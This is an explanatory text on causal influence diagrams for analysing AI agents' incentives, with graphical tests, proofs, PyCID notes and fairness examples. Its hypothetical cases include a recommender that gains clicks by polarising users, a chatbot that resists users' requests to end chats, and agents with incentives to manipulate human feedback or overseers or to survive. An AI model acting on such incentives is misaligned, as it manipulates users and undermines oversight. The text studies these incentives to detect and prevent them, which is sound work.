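The program gains the difference between 0.676 and 0.34 by making users more polarised than a neutral post would leave them. The definition of an instrumental control incentive compares these two quantities. U_{O_d} differs from the result of making everyone calm, which would also change the users who were polarised from the start, so the inflammatory post would get a click only 10% of the time.

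Carey, Langlois and colleagues give another example, in which a lecturer can put a lecture online. This could change students' test results both directly and through attendance. When the lecture takes place in person, the nested counterfactual is how students would do on the test if the lecture were still in person but attendance were what it would have been online.

Carey draws such comparisons as a "twin graph", which contains two copies of the model, one with the actual post and one with the alternative. Both copies use the same exogenous variables, so they show the same user with the same persuadability and readiness to click.

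### Why probabilities alone are not enough

A CID with ordinary probability tables would be enough to calculate every expected value in the table of policies. Carey explains the extra functions using Pearl's three kinds of question: how variables are associated, what an intervention would do, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. An ordinary influence diagram gives the results of choosing a policy. A CID with probability tables also gives the effects of intervening on other variables, and a SCIM adds counterfactuals.

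Two sets of functions can agree on the effects of all interventions and still give different counterfactuals. For example, a user who was polarised from the start and clicked on an inflammatory post must have ε_U from 1 to 9. In the table of functions above, polarised users click on neutral posts if ε_U is 1 or 2, so the chance that this user would have clicked on a neutral post is 2 in 9. If polarised users instead clicked on neutral posts when ε_U is 9 or 10, their overall chance of clicking on one would still be 0.2, but the chance for this user would be 1 in 9. Showing different posts to different users could not reveal which function was right, however many users there were.

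The figure of 0.34 depends less on how someone writes the functions. Any SCIM with this diagram and these probabilities gives the same figure, but only because the exogenous variables are independent. The calculation assumes that persuadable users would have clicked on inflammatory posts as rarely as resistant users do if they had stayed calm. Records of real users can't confirm this, because a persuadable user who sees an inflammatory post doesn't stay calm.

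Carey calls a question "cross-world" if it requires a variable to have two incompatible settings at once. He reports that critics object to such questions because the answers depend on assumptions that no experiment can test. The definitions of several incentives have this problem. He considers it minor when using the graph to find out whether an incentive is possible, but more serious when measuring how strong an incentive is. Researchers can often calculate upper and lower limits on a cross-world quantity even when they can't determine it exactly.

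### Why every arrow must be causal

In the garden example, drawing an arrow from Forecast to Weather didn't affect the choice of when to water, but it gave the wrong incentives. Everitt and colleagues make the same point with two pairs of diagrams. The diagrams in each pair give the same probabilities under every policy but different results under interventions.

In the first pair, the agent sets D to 0 or 1, and a chance node W copies it. Carey gives the following functions for the utility, where the first diagram is the true one:

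- U = W + D, with arrows to U from both W and D.
- U = 2 · D, with an arrow to U from D only.

W always equals D, so U is 0 or 2 in both diagrams, depending on the decision. If the agent chooses 1 while an intervention holds W at 0, U drops to 1 in the true diagram but stays at 2 in the other. The agent gets part of its utility by influencing W, but the second diagram rules this out because it has no arrow from W to U.

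This example works only because W is an exact copy of D. If W sometimes differed from D by accident, we could detect the missing arrow from a record of the three variables alone.

The other two diagrams are harder to tell apart because they differ only in the direction of one arrow between two chance nodes upstream of the decision, and random variation doesn't help. The same problem can arise in the recommender if someone draws M → I instead of I → M. The probability tables then need new entries, with the estimate being "polarised" for 38% of users. About 63% of those users are polarised, compared with about 10% of the rest. With these entries, the reversed diagram gives exactly the same probabilities as the original under every policy, and the same optimal policy.

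Suppose somebody changes every estimate to "polarised". In reality this has no effect on users' opinions, and the optimal policy still gets 0.676 clicks per post. According to the reversed diagram, 63% of users would start out polarised and clicks would rise to 0.78 per post, so the program would gain from tampering with its estimates. The reversed diagram also has no directed path from the user's opinion to the post, so it wrongly rules out any policy under which changing a user's opinion would change what the program shows them.

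All four diagrams satisfy Heckerman and Shachter's 1994 condition that a different decision can change a variable only if it also changes one of that variable's parents. In the first pair, D is a parent of both W and U, so the missing arrow doesn't violate the condition. In the second pair, no decision can affect either variable joined by the reversed arrow, so the condition doesn't apply to that arrow.

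The weaker condition becomes strong enough if every variable has a decision that can set it. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* (2013) calls this a "set decision". For a car battery, the options are to make it good, make it bad or do nothing. If the user's initial opinion had a set decision, choosing "polarised" could change the estimate without changing any of its parents in the reversed diagram, so that diagram would fail the condition. A set decision for W would also reveal the missing arrow in the first pair. Everitt and colleagues point out that adding such a decision for every node makes the diagram fully causal.

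Heckerman and Shachter also described a "canonical form" that comes close to a SCIM. Every variable that a decision can affect becomes a deterministic function, and all randomness comes from "mapping variables" that no decision can affect. For the later opinion, a mapping variable would record whether a user ends up polarised after both posts, after the inflammatory one only, or after neither. Unlike exogenous variables in a SCIM, mapping variables can depend on one another. Everitt and colleagues consider this form the closest alternative to their own. But it supports counterfactuals only downstream of decisions, and finding out whether a program responds to a user's initial opinion requires a counterfactual about something upstream.

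Everitt and colleagues note that their results about which observations are useful don't need the stricter rule. These results also hold for influence diagrams that aren't causal, since they depend only on the probabilities under each policy.

### The PyCID library

These calculations are short enough to do by hand, but those for larger models aren't. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a free Python library for building and solving causal influence diagrams. The library builds on pgmpy, which handles Bayesian networks, and NetworkX, which handles graphs.

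The user first gives PyCID a list of arrows and the names of the decision and utility nodes. PyCID treats all other nodes as chance nodes and can then draw the diagram. If there is a single decision, it can also list the nodes for which the graph admits each of four incentives: value of information, response incentives, value of control and instrumental control incentives.

To get numerical results, the user also lists the options at each decision and gives every other node a probability distribution or a function of its parents, which can be random. One built-in function copies a parent's value with a chosen probability, as the recommender's estimate does. PyCID can then return an optimal policy, its expected utility, and the expected utility after an intervention or in a particular situation. For the recommender, these methods should give the inflammatory post for both values of the estimate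 and an expected utility of 0.676 clicks. The library can also calculate the value of an observation and handle diagrams with several agents.

The 2021 version didn't support structural causal models, so it had no built-in way to calculate a nested counterfactual such as U_{O_d}. Fox and colleagues listed this as future work, along with measuring the size of response and control incentives. A user can still calculate a nested counterfactual by entering the exogenous variables and both halves of a twin graph as ordinary nodes.

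*PyCID*, the Causal Incentives project's Python package, is still available but doesn't appear to be actively maintained. According to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, the last code change and the last release, version 0.8.2, were both on 19 September 2023. An automated check in August 2025 found no new code or activity on reported issues in the previous 90 days. The package page lists version 0.8.2 as the release to install, for Python 3.8 or later.

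Users who copy code from the 2021 paper will have to edit some of it. Since version 0.7, the argument names in a node's function must exactly match the names of the node's parents, including capitalization, but the paper's examples use lower case. Version 0.8 also removed several methods for finding equilibria between agents.

pyAgrum, a C++ and Python library for influence diagrams and many other graphical models, can also solve diagrams. In 2021, Fox and colleagues found that it was hard to install and did not support causal or multi-agent diagrams.

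## Working out what information the agent would use

The gardener from the first section, who values wet grass at 10 and the water at 5, could do no better than 5 without a forecast, by running the sprinkler every day. Now suppose the gardener sees the forecast before deciding. After a dry forecast the chance of a front is just under 10%, so running the sprinkler is still best. After a rain forecast the chance is about 63%, and leaving the sprinkler off gives 6.3 on average. Dry forecasts come on 62% of days, so a gardener who follows the forecast gets

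0.62 × 5 + 0.38 × 6.3 ≈ 5.5.

An observation is material if removing its information link lowers the best expected utility the agent can reach. The forecast is material because without it the gardener's best expected utility falls from 5.5 to 5. In a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a similar gardener who also knows whether the newspaper came that morning. That observation is immaterial because the newspaper has nothing to do with the lawn.

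The definition compares the best policy with the link and the best policy without it, so the agent may change its policy when it loses the observation. An agent can therefore use an immaterial observation without gaining anything from it, for instance to choose between two equally good options.

Value of information extends the idea to variables that the agent doesn't see. To calculate it, we add an information link from the variable to the decision and compare the best expected utility with and without that link. The variable can't be a descendant of the decision, or the link would create a cycle. A gardener who could see the front itself would run the sprinkler only on days without one, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5. The weather's value of information is therefore 1 for a gardener who already has the forecast and 1.5 for one who doesn't.

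If an unobserved variable has value of information, the agent may try to infer it. In a 2019 paper on incentives, Everitt and colleagues describe a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. It can't observe the person's physical activity, so it relies on a step count from a fitness tracker. An agent may also observe the variable in a way the diagram doesn't include, like a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards.

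### A test for useful information

Calculating these values requires numbers, but the graph alone can sometimes show that a variable is useless. An observation is requisite if the graph does not d-separate it from the utility nodes that the decision can affect, given the decision and all the other observations. Unlike being material, being requisite depends only on the graph and not on the model's numbers.

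The procedure below, adapted from the 2019 paper, tests any variable X in a diagram with one decision:

1. Check that X is not a descendant of the decision. If it is, the test doesn't apply.
2. Mark the decision and every observation except X.
3. Follow the arrows forwards from the decision to find the utility nodes it can affect. Start at one of them.
4. Walk backwards, against the arrows. At any unmarked node, you may turn and walk forwards instead. Never walk through a marked node.
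5. If you reach a marked node while walking forwards, you may turn there and walk backwards again along any arrow into it.
6. Try every route, from each of the utility nodes in step 3. If a route reaches X, the graph admits value of information for X, which means that X has it in at least one model with this graph. If X is already observed, it is requisite. If no route reaches X, it has no value of information in any such model.

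The recommender has one observation, the estimate M. This observation is requisite because we can follow the arrows backwards from the clicks U, through the later opinion O, to the initial opinion I, and then forwards to M.

Step 5 covers colliders. Suppose a second person sometimes uses the account, and a new node N records whether this happened last week. N affects only the estimate (N → M). If the program knew N, it could judge how far to trust its estimate, even though N on its own gives no information about the current user's opinion or clicks. The test picks this up because M is marked when we test N, so a walk from U through O and I to M can turn at M and reach N.

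### The grade predictor

*Agent Incentives*, the 2021 paper that supplied the recommender, also has an example about fairness. A university uses a program to predict applicants' grades and decides whom to admit partly on that basis. It wants accurate predictions but doesn't want the program to treat people differently because of their race or gender. The program sees each applicant's gender and high school:

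Race → High school → Education → Grade → Accuracy

High school ⇢ Predicted grade → Accuracy

Gender ⇢ Predicted grade

The predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility. Education stands for the quality of teaching an applicant received. Everitt and colleagues assume that, in this hypothetical group of applicants, race affects which school a person attends and gender does not affect grades.

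To test whether the high school is requisite, we mark the predicted grade and gender. We can still trace a path from Accuracy back through Grade and Education to High school, so the school is requisite.

To test gender, we mark the predicted grade and the high school. When we trace the arrows back from Accuracy, we now stop at High school. The other arrow into Accuracy comes from the predicted grade, which is also marked. No route reaches Gender, so it is nonrequisite.

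Race isn't observed, so we mark the predicted grade, the high school and gender. The walk again stops at High school. Race has no value of information, because it adds no information about grades once the program has the school as an input. The quality of the applicant's education and the grade itself do have value of information, since the walk reaches both.

Some invented figures illustrate the size of these effects. Suppose the applicants come from two racial groups of equal size. In the first group 80% attend school A, in the second 30% do, and everyone else attends school B. At university, 70% of students from school A and 40% of those from school B get a high grade. The program scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

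The best policy predicts a high grade for applicants from school A and a low one for applicants from school B. It is right 65.5% of the time. Without the school as an input, the program would predict a high grade for everyone and be right 56.5% of the time, so including the school raises accuracy by 9 percentage points. Adding an applicant's race as a second input leaves accuracy at 65.5%.

### Why the test is sound and complete

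A graphical test is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive, the incentive is absent from every model with that graph. In Carey's formulation, it is complete if, whenever it doesn't rule out an incentive, the incentive is present in at least one model with that graph. Neither property is much use alone, because a test could be sound by never ruling anything out, or complete by always doing so.

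Enrico Fagiuoli and Marco Zaffalon published the test for observations in 1998 and showed that it was sound. Researchers at the time wanted it mainly to speed up the search for an optimal policy. With two options and ten yes-or-no observations, an agent has 2^1024 policies that don't randomise. Ignoring one observation reduces this to 2^512.

The soundness proof relies on d-separation, which in the grade example guarantees that, for a given school and prediction, the chance that the prediction is right doesn't depend on gender. We can change any optimal policy so that, for each school, it gives everyone the prediction it used to give women. That prediction was best for women, and at a given school every prediction is as likely to be right for men as for women, so it is best for men too. The new policy is optimal without using gender, so removing the link doesn't lower the expected utility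 the agent can achieve. The same argument works for any nonrequisite observation.

An agent that could do without any one of several observations can't always do without all of them. If two thermometers always agree, an agent that has one doesn't need the other, but losing both could hurt it. The graphical test counts both as requisite if the temperature matters to the agent, because both depend on the temperature and a walk can turn at that node to reach either of them. An agent can ignore all the nonrequisite observations together, since Everitt and colleagues prove that these are jointly d-separated from the utility given the decision and the requisite observations.

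Proving completeness takes more than d-separation. If M is d-connected to U, some choice of numbers makes clicks depend on the estimate. But that dependence may not change the expected number of clicks, and even if it does, the same post may be best for every estimate. So for every graph that passes the test, the proof has to construct a model in which the agent does worse without the observation.

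In the construction for the recommender, the initial opinion I is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and M and O both copy it. The program chooses D to be +1 or −1, and the utility is U = O × D. A program that sees M can match it and always get 1, while a program that doesn't see M has to guess and gets 0 on average. Completeness only requires one such model for each graph, so it doesn't matter that these functions are nothing like a real recommender and that the post has no effect on opinions.

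If the path contains a collider, the construction makes that variable the product of its two neighbours. With the second user included, M = N × I. Neither M nor N alone gives any information about the user's opinion, but multiplying them gives I, so N is worth knowing even though it has no effect on clicks.

Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen attempted a completeness proof in 1999. Their criterion was whether an observation is d-connected to the utility given all the agent's observations. Taken literally, those observations include the one being tested, and learning something already known can't reveal anything new. Everitt and colleagues point out that the criterion would therefore miss the high school in the grade example, so it isn't sound. To fix this, the conditioning set must leave out the tested observation and include the decision. Without the decision, gender would be connected to accuracy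 through the predicted grade.

Nielsen and Jensen's proof had another gap because it showed only that the probabilities of different utilities could depend on the observation, not that the observation could change what the agent was able to achieve. Everitt and colleagues believe theirs is the first correct proof. Two other groups, both including Elias Bareinboim, found the result independently in 2020.

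### When the graph admits an incentive that the system doesn't have

A graph admits an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it, and the system under study may not be that model. The recommender's graph admits value of information for the estimate, but with the figures from the last section the estimate is worthless:

| Expected clicks | Neutral post | Inflammatory post |
|---|---|---|
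| Estimate is calm | 0.471 | 0.611 |
| Estimate is polarised | 0.311 | 0.782 |

The estimate helps to predict clicks. An inflammatory post has 0.782 expected clicks if the estimate is "polarised" and 0.611 if it is "calm". But the inflammatory post has more expected clicks than the alternative under either estimate, so the program averages 0.676 clicks per post with or without the estimate.

Now suppose inflammatory posts polarise only 30% of calm users instead of 60%. When the estimate is "calm", the neutral post still gets 0.471 clicks, but the inflammatory one gets only 0.394. The best policy is to match the post to the estimate, which gives 0.556 clicks on average. Without the estimate, the best policy would be to show everyone inflammatory posts, which gives 0.508 clicks. The estimate is now worth about 0.048 clicks per post, although the graph hasn't changed.

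It would be useful to know how often a system has an incentive that its graph admits. Christopher Meek answered the corresponding question for d-connection in 1995, when he proved that two d-connected variables are dependent under almost all choices of probabilities. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues thought that his result could probably be adapted to incentives. Carey suggests a similar argument in his 2024 thesis but treats the question as open.

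The recommender is a counterexample to the most direct version of such a result. The estimate is worthless at every polarisation rate above the 41% threshold from the last section, even if the other figures change slightly, so models without the incentive are not rare. The incentive can be absent because the program has only two options, and one can be much better than the other. An agent that could adjust its decision by small amounts, such as a heating controller with a dial, would probably use most information relevant to its utility.

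If the test doesn't rule out an incentive, a designer therefore needs numbers, or at least a good idea of which options are best in which circumstances, to find out whether the incentive exists.

### What the decision responds to

A variable has value of information if the agent would gain from knowing it, even if the agent has no way to find it out. Carey and colleagues give the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. Altitude still has value of information, but it can't affect what the pilot does.

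A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. A policy responds to a variable if some intervention on that variable would change the decision for at least one setting of the exogenous variables. The policy is fixed before the intervention, so the agent can't adapt its rule to the change. The agent doesn't need to observe the variable. The gardener who follows the forecast also responds to the weather, because a different weather front would usually have produced a different forecast.

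To test for a response incentive, we first form the minimal reduction of the diagram:

1. Test every observation to see whether it is requisite.
2. Delete the information links from all the observations that are not requisite. The remaining diagram is the minimal reduction.
3. Follow the arrows forwards from X in this diagram. If a path leads to the decision, the graph admits a response incentive on X. Otherwise no model with this graph has one.

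The minimal reduction is needed because a variable can have a path to the decision through an observation that the agent has no use for. Carey and colleagues describe a lecturer who wants students to do well on a test and has to decide whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer knows how many graduate students are in the class, which affects attendance, and has also read the reviews of their own recent paper. The graph admits a response incentive on the number of graduate students, but not on the reviews, since the minimal reduction removes their link to the decision. It doesn't admit one on student illness either, because the lecturer can't know about illness in advance, even though it affects attendance.

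This test is also sound and complete. If the minimal reduction has no path from X to the decision, some optimal policy uses only the requisite observations, and changing X cannot affect its decisions. To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues reuse the construction with +1 and −1. Setting X to 0 makes the requisite observation 0 as well, so the agent can no longer match its decision to the hidden variable. Its expected utility falls from 1 to 0, so its decision must have depended on X.

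In the recommender, the graph admits response incentives on both the estimate and the initial opinion. With the original figures, neither variable has a response incentive, because the optimal policy always shows inflammatory posts. Both variables have one if the posts polarise only 30% of calm users.

In the grade predictor, we delete the link from gender and keep the one from the high school. Neither race nor gender has value of information. The graph still admits a response incentive on race, because the path Race → High school ⇢ Predicted grade remains, but it admits none on gender.

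Suppose the university now hides applicants' schools from the program. The program's only remaining observation is gender, which is still nonrequisite, so the minimal reduction has no information links at all. The response incentive on race disappears. But High school is no longer marked when we test race for value of information, so a walk from Accuracy can pass through it and reach Race. This table shows which incentives the graph admits before and after the change:

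| | Value of information, school visible | Response incentive, school visible | Value of information, school hidden | Response incentive, school hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| High school | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Education | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Grade | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Gender | No | No | No | No |

With the invented figures, hiding the school lowers accuracy from 65.5% to 56.5%. If the program then had access to applicants' race, it would predict low grades for the whole second group and raise its accuracy to 57.5%. Training for accuracy would favor even this small gain. The university would also have to watch for indirect access to race. If it added applicants' postcodes, and race affected where people lived, the postcode would be requisite and the response incentive on race would return.

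### Response incentives and fairness

Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a definition of fairness in 2017 that asks whether a person would have received the same decision if their race, gender or other sensitive attribute had been different. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute A if

P(D_a′ = d | observations, A = a) = P(D = d | observations, A = a)

for every decision d, every set of observations that can occur together with a, and every alternative value a′. Here D_a′ is the decision the person would have received if someone had set A to a′.

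The best policy predicts a low grade for an applicant from the second group who attended school B. Had this applicant belonged to the first group, they might have attended school A and received a high prediction. The invented percentages imply that this would happen for at least five in seven such applicants, though they don't determine the exact share. The policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to race, even though the program never sees an applicant's race and treats everyone from the same school alike.

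Everitt and colleagues prove that in any model with one decision, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive. If there is no response incentive, some optimal policy doesn't respond to the attribute, and that policy is fair. The converse is harder to prove because a policy that randomises can be fair and still respond to the attribute. Changing the attribute may change which option the policy picks for a particular person while leaving the probabilities the same. The proof replaces the random choice with a rule that always takes the first option on a list of those the policy might have picked. The new policy is still optimal and no longer responds to the attribute. So if any optimal policy is fair, there is no response incentive.

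Under this definition, unfairness is possible whenever there is a directed path from the attribute to the decision. The grade predictor could be unfair with respect to gender or race, but only race has a response incentive. A badly trained program might still use gender, and an optimal one might use it to choose between equally good predictions. Deleting the link from gender to the prediction would prevent both without reducing accuracy. Hiding the school from the predictor removes every path from race to the prediction, so no policy could then be counterfactually unfair with respect to race.

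Some people would say that counterfactual fairness is too strict. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a lower proportion of women than of men, largely because women applied to more competitive departments. Gender affected admission through the choice of department, which counts as counterfactually unfair. Carey cites Silvia Chiappa's argument that the university was not unfair, since applicants had chosen their departments freely.

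Everitt and colleagues use this case to show that value of information can distinguish two hypothetical universities whose graphs admit the same response incentive. Both universities look at an applicant's choice of department and not at gender. One wants to fill each department with the right number of students. The other secretly wants fewer women and uses the department as a clue to gender. Both graphs contain the same path from gender through department to admission, so both admit a response incentive on gender. But only the second university's objective depends on gender, and only its graph admits value of information for gender once the department is known.

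Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider may not know what a university is trying to achieve. The comparison is easier for a program, because the person who trains it knows its objective. A positive result still needs checking, and a negative one doesn't mean that the attribute has no effect on the decision, as the grade predictor shows.

### When a response is wanted

In other cases, designers want the agent to respond to what it observes, such as a person's instruction to shut down. Carey includes obeying such instructions among his conditions for safe shutdown. The agent needs an information link from the instruction, but the link doesn't give it a reason to obey.

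Suppose a cleaning robot scores a point for each room it cleans, and a supervisor tells it to stop when a child is nearby:

Child nearby → Instruction ⇢ Action → Score

The robot learns from the instruction that a child is nearby, but its score doesn't depend on that, so the instruction is nonrequisite and an optimal robot can ignore it. If the robot also loses points for hurting someone, the diagram needs an arrow from Child nearby to Score. The instruction then becomes requisite if the robot can't see the child for itself. If it can, and the instruction contains no other information, the minimal reduction again leaves out the link from the instruction to the robot's decision.

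An agent with a response incentive may still respond in the wrong way. Carey describes a chatbot trained to maximise the time that people spend talking to it. A request to end the conversation is useful information for the chatbot because it shows that the person is about to leave. The chatbot might respond by opening a new chat window to keep the conversation going. The graph can show whether the request could affect an optimal decision, but not whether the chatbot would stop when asked or use the request to keep the person talking. Everitt and colleagues leave for future work the question of how to get agents to respond appropriately.

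## Working out what the agent would want to influence

The chatbot at the end of the last section is scored by how long people talk to it, so it would do best if nobody asked to end the conversation. Carey notes that it may be able to bring this about by shaping the conversation. An agent has this kind of incentive when it gains by changing something, and the arrows can rule out such incentives in much the same way as they rule out incentives for information.

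The oldest measure is value of control, which Shachter introduced in 1986. It is the gain in best expected utility if the agent could also set a variable, whether or not it really can. Everitt and colleagues define it for a SCIM. A non-decision variable X has positive value of control if

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π, g} E_π[U_g],

where U is the total utility and g is a soft intervention that gives X a new function. On the right-hand side the agent chooses the policy and the new function together, so it can adapt its decisions to the change.

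The recommender, with its invented figures, has four variables that the program might like to set:

| Variable the program could also set | Best setting | Expected clicks | Value of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.676 | – |
| Initial opinion, I | Everyone polarised | 0.9 | 0.224 |
| Estimate, M | Makes no difference | 0.676 | 0 |
| Later opinion, O | Everyone polarised | 0.9 | 0.224 |
| Clicks, U | Everyone clicks | 1 | 0.324 |

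Polarised users click on 90% of inflammatory posts, so a program that could set either opinion would polarise everyone and show them only inflammatory posts. It would gain nothing by setting the estimate, because it shows inflammatory posts whatever the estimate is.

In the variation where inflammatory posts polarise only 30% of calm users, the best policy does use the estimate and gets 0.556 clicks. If the program could make the estimate always right, it would get 0.62. So controlling a variable can be valuable because the variable carries information to the decision, even if it has no other effect on the outcome.

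### The test for value of control

The test again uses the minimal reduction, which is the diagram without the information links that can be identified as useless from the graph alone. The graph admits positive value of control for X if the minimal reduction has a path that follows the arrows from X to a utility node. If there is no such path, X doesn't have positive value of control in any model with this graph. A utility node always meets the condition, because the path can have length zero.

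The recommender's minimal reduction is the same as its original diagram, and every node except the decision has a path to the clicks, so all four variables pass the test. However, the estimate has no value of control with the original figures.

In the grade predictor, the only path from gender to accuracy is Gender ⇢ Predicted grade → Accuracy. The minimal reduction removes the first arrow because it is a useless information link, so gender has no value of control. Race, high school, education and grade all still have a path to accuracy, so they meet the criterion. Shachter had already noted that a variable must be an ancestor of a utility node to have value of control, but that condition alone would not rule out gender.

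To see why the test is sound, suppose X has no path to utility in the minimal reduction and the agent could replace the function for X. After the replacement, some optimal policy still uses only the requisite observations. X cannot affect utility under that policy, so the agent could have used the same policy and done equally well without changing X.

For each graph that meets the criterion, the completeness proof needs a model in which the agent would benefit from controlling X. If the path from X to utility avoids the decision, Everitt and colleagues set X to 0 and let each later node on the path copy the one before. The utility is then 0, and an agent that could set X to 1 would raise the utility to 1. If the path runs through the decision, they reuse the model from the last section in which setting X to 0 removes the agent's information. X starts at 0, and an agent that could set it to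 1 would raise its expected utility from 0 to 1.

### From value of control to instrumental control

The problem with value of control is that variables the agent can't affect can have it too. A chess program would win every game if its opponents resigned before the first move, so their resignation has value of control, although no move the program plays can bring it about.

The grade predictor has the same problem. With the figures from the last section, it is right 65.5% of the time. If every applicant came from the first racial group, it would be right 68% of the time, and if every applicant had attended school A, 70%. Race and high school both have positive value of control, but a program that only predicts grades can't change either. A designer who treated each positive value as a warning would spend a lot of time guarding against influence the program can't have.

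Everitt and colleagues therefore proposed the instrumental control incentive, which takes into account what the decision can affect. It uses the nested counterfactual U_{X_d}, the utility the agent would get if its actual decision stood but X took the value it would have had after decision d. For a given set of observations, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy π*, some decision d gives

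E_π*[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E_π*[U | observations].

Suppose the agent could choose its effect on X separately from all the other effects of its decision. The agent has an incentive to influence X if that choice would change its expected utility.

In the recommender example, the later opinion has an instrumental control incentive, because clicks fall from 0.676 to 0.34 if the program still shows the inflammatory post but opinions develop as they would after a neutral one. The initial opinion has no such incentive, even though controlling either opinion would add the same 0.224 clicks. The program can't affect the initial opinion, so it stays the same whatever post we imagine, and clicks stay at 0.676.

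The definition applies to one set of observations at a time, because a gain in one situation could otherwise cancel a loss in another. The recommender has two situations:

| | Share of users | Actual clicks | Clicks if opinions moved as after a neutral post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate is calm | 62% | 0.611 | 0.177 |
| Estimate is polarised | 38% | 0.782 | 0.605 |
| All users | 100% | 0.676 | 0.340 |

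The incentive exists in both, but most of the gain comes from users the program believes to be calm. About 54% of them change their opinion because of the post, compared with 22% of the others, many of whom were already polarised. Each user who changes becomes 80 percentage points more likely to click on an inflammatory post.

### Direct and indirect effects

In 2001, Pearl used the term "natural indirect effect" for the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on X when, under every optimal policy, its decision has a natural indirect effect on utility through X.

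Separating the two parts of the effect reveals something about the recommender that the totals hide. Switching from neutral posts to inflammatory ones raises clicks from 0.41 to 0.676, a gain of 0.266. We can make the switch in two stages:

1. Show everyone inflammatory posts, but leave their opinions as they would be after neutral posts. Clicks fall from 0.41 to 0.34.
2. Let opinions respond to the inflammatory posts. Clicks rise from 0.34 to 0.676.

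If posts did not change people's opinions, showing everyone inflammatory posts would be worse than showing everyone neutral ones. The inflammatory policy does better only because it changes what people think.

The incentive can also be to leave a variable alone. If inflammatory posts polarise only 30% of calm users, the best policy shows neutral posts to users whose estimate is "calm" and gets 0.471 clicks from them. If their opinions moved as they would after an inflammatory post, the same neutral posts would get only 0.390. The program benefits from keeping these users calm, which also counts as an instrumental control incentive on their opinion.

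The name "instrumental control incentive" is slightly misleading, because the definition requires only that the two expected utilities differ. Suppose calm users click on 90% of inflammatory posts and polarised users on 60%, with everything else as in the original model. Showing everyone inflammatory posts is still the program's best choice, and it gets an expected 0.684 clicks. But the program would get 0.81 if its posts did not affect opinions. Polarising people therefore lowers its expected clicks, yet the later opinion still meets the definition of an instrumental control incentive. When calculating the incentive, the sign of the difference matters as well as its size.

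### The test for instrumental control

The graphical test is easier to apply than the one for value of control:

1. Follow the arrows forwards from the decision and mark every node you reach.
2. Follow the arrows backwards from each utility node, and mark that node and every node you reach.
3. The graph admits an instrumental control incentive on each non-decision node with both marks, and on no others.

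A node has both marks if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through that node to a utility node. The minimal reduction is unnecessary here because a diagram with one decision has no information links downstream of that decision.

In the recommender, the initial opinion and the estimate have only the second mark, while the later opinion and the clicks have both. A program that maximises clicks obviously has an incentive to influence them, so the later opinion is the result that matters to the designers. In the grade predictor, only accuracy has both marks. The university can be sure that an optimal predictor gains nothing by changing who applies or how they are taught, provided the diagram is correct and predictions don't affect grades. The stock price predictor from the second section doesn't meet this condition, because its predictions can move the price they are meant to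 match. The price therefore lies on a path from its decision to its reward.

The test also gives different results for the two training schemes in that section. The reward-modelling diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the person's feedback, which lies on a path from the agent's action to the reward. The one-round CIRL diagram admits value of control for the person's preferences but rules out an instrumental control incentive on them, because the agent's action can't affect them. Everitt and colleagues connect this kind of result with Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced AI system would try to manipulate its objective or the person overseeing it. Carey connects it with Stephen Omohundro's hypothesis that such systems would try to survive and acquire computing power, whatever their final goal.

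The soundness proof has two cases. If there is no path from the decision to X, then X_d equals X for every setting of the exogenous variables, so replacing X with X_d doesn't change the utility. If there is no path from X to a utility node, changing X doesn't affect the utility. In both cases U_{X_d} equals U in every setting, so the two averages are equal. The argument works for any policy, optimal or not.

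The completeness proof starts with any path from the decision through X to a utility node. The agent chooses 0 or 1, every later node on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is set to 0. The only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0, the utility would be 0, so X has an instrumental control incentive.

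In this small model, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X even though X has no value of control. The agent already gets the highest possible utility, so being able to set X directly would add nothing. The incentive therefore isn't simply value of control plus the ability to exert it, although Everitt and colleagues introduce it as a combination of the two ideas. Likewise, a heating controller that can always reach the ideal temperature has an instrumental control incentive on the temperature but would gain nothing from more control over it. The relationship is simpler at the level of graphs, where any node that passes the test for instrumental control also passes the one for value of control.

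### What counts as an intention

People often want to know whether an agent meant to do something, for instance to assign blame or decide whether a recommender is manipulating its users. Several researchers have used causal models to define intention, and their definitions are similar but not identical to that of the instrumental control incentive.

In 2015 Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used influence diagrams with causal arrows to model human decisions. They worked out which variables a person intends to influence by considering what would change if nodes were deleted from the diagram. Everitt and colleagues considered this method more refined than their own concept in one way, because it picks out only the variables that determine what the optimal policy does. But they found the definition not formal enough and weren't sure it works for every diagram.

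Joseph Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner gave a formal definition in 2018. An agent that follows policy π intends to influence X if some alternative policy would be at least as good once X was guaranteed to turn out as it does under π. In symbols, for an alternative policy π′,

E_π′[U_{X_π}] ≥ E_π[U].

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues build on the same idea in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). Their simplest example is Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow.

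Sometimes it takes several outcomes to explain an action. In another of their examples, Alice gives money to charity because she wants to help people, look generous to her friends and pay less tax. No single benefit would persuade her to give. Both definitions therefore use a smallest set of variables that, when guaranteed together, would make an alternative as good as what the agent did. Alice's donation also signs her up for a newsletter, but the newsletter is not in the smallest set, so she did not intend to receive it.

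Ward and colleagues depart from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition of intention when it comes to particular outcomes. Suppose a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who has a small chance of surviving with surgery and none without it, and the patient dies. The robot intended to influence whether the patient lived, but it did not intend the death. For an agent to intend a particular outcome, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that the outcome must be possible under the agent's policy and must be the best of the possible outcomes for the agent.

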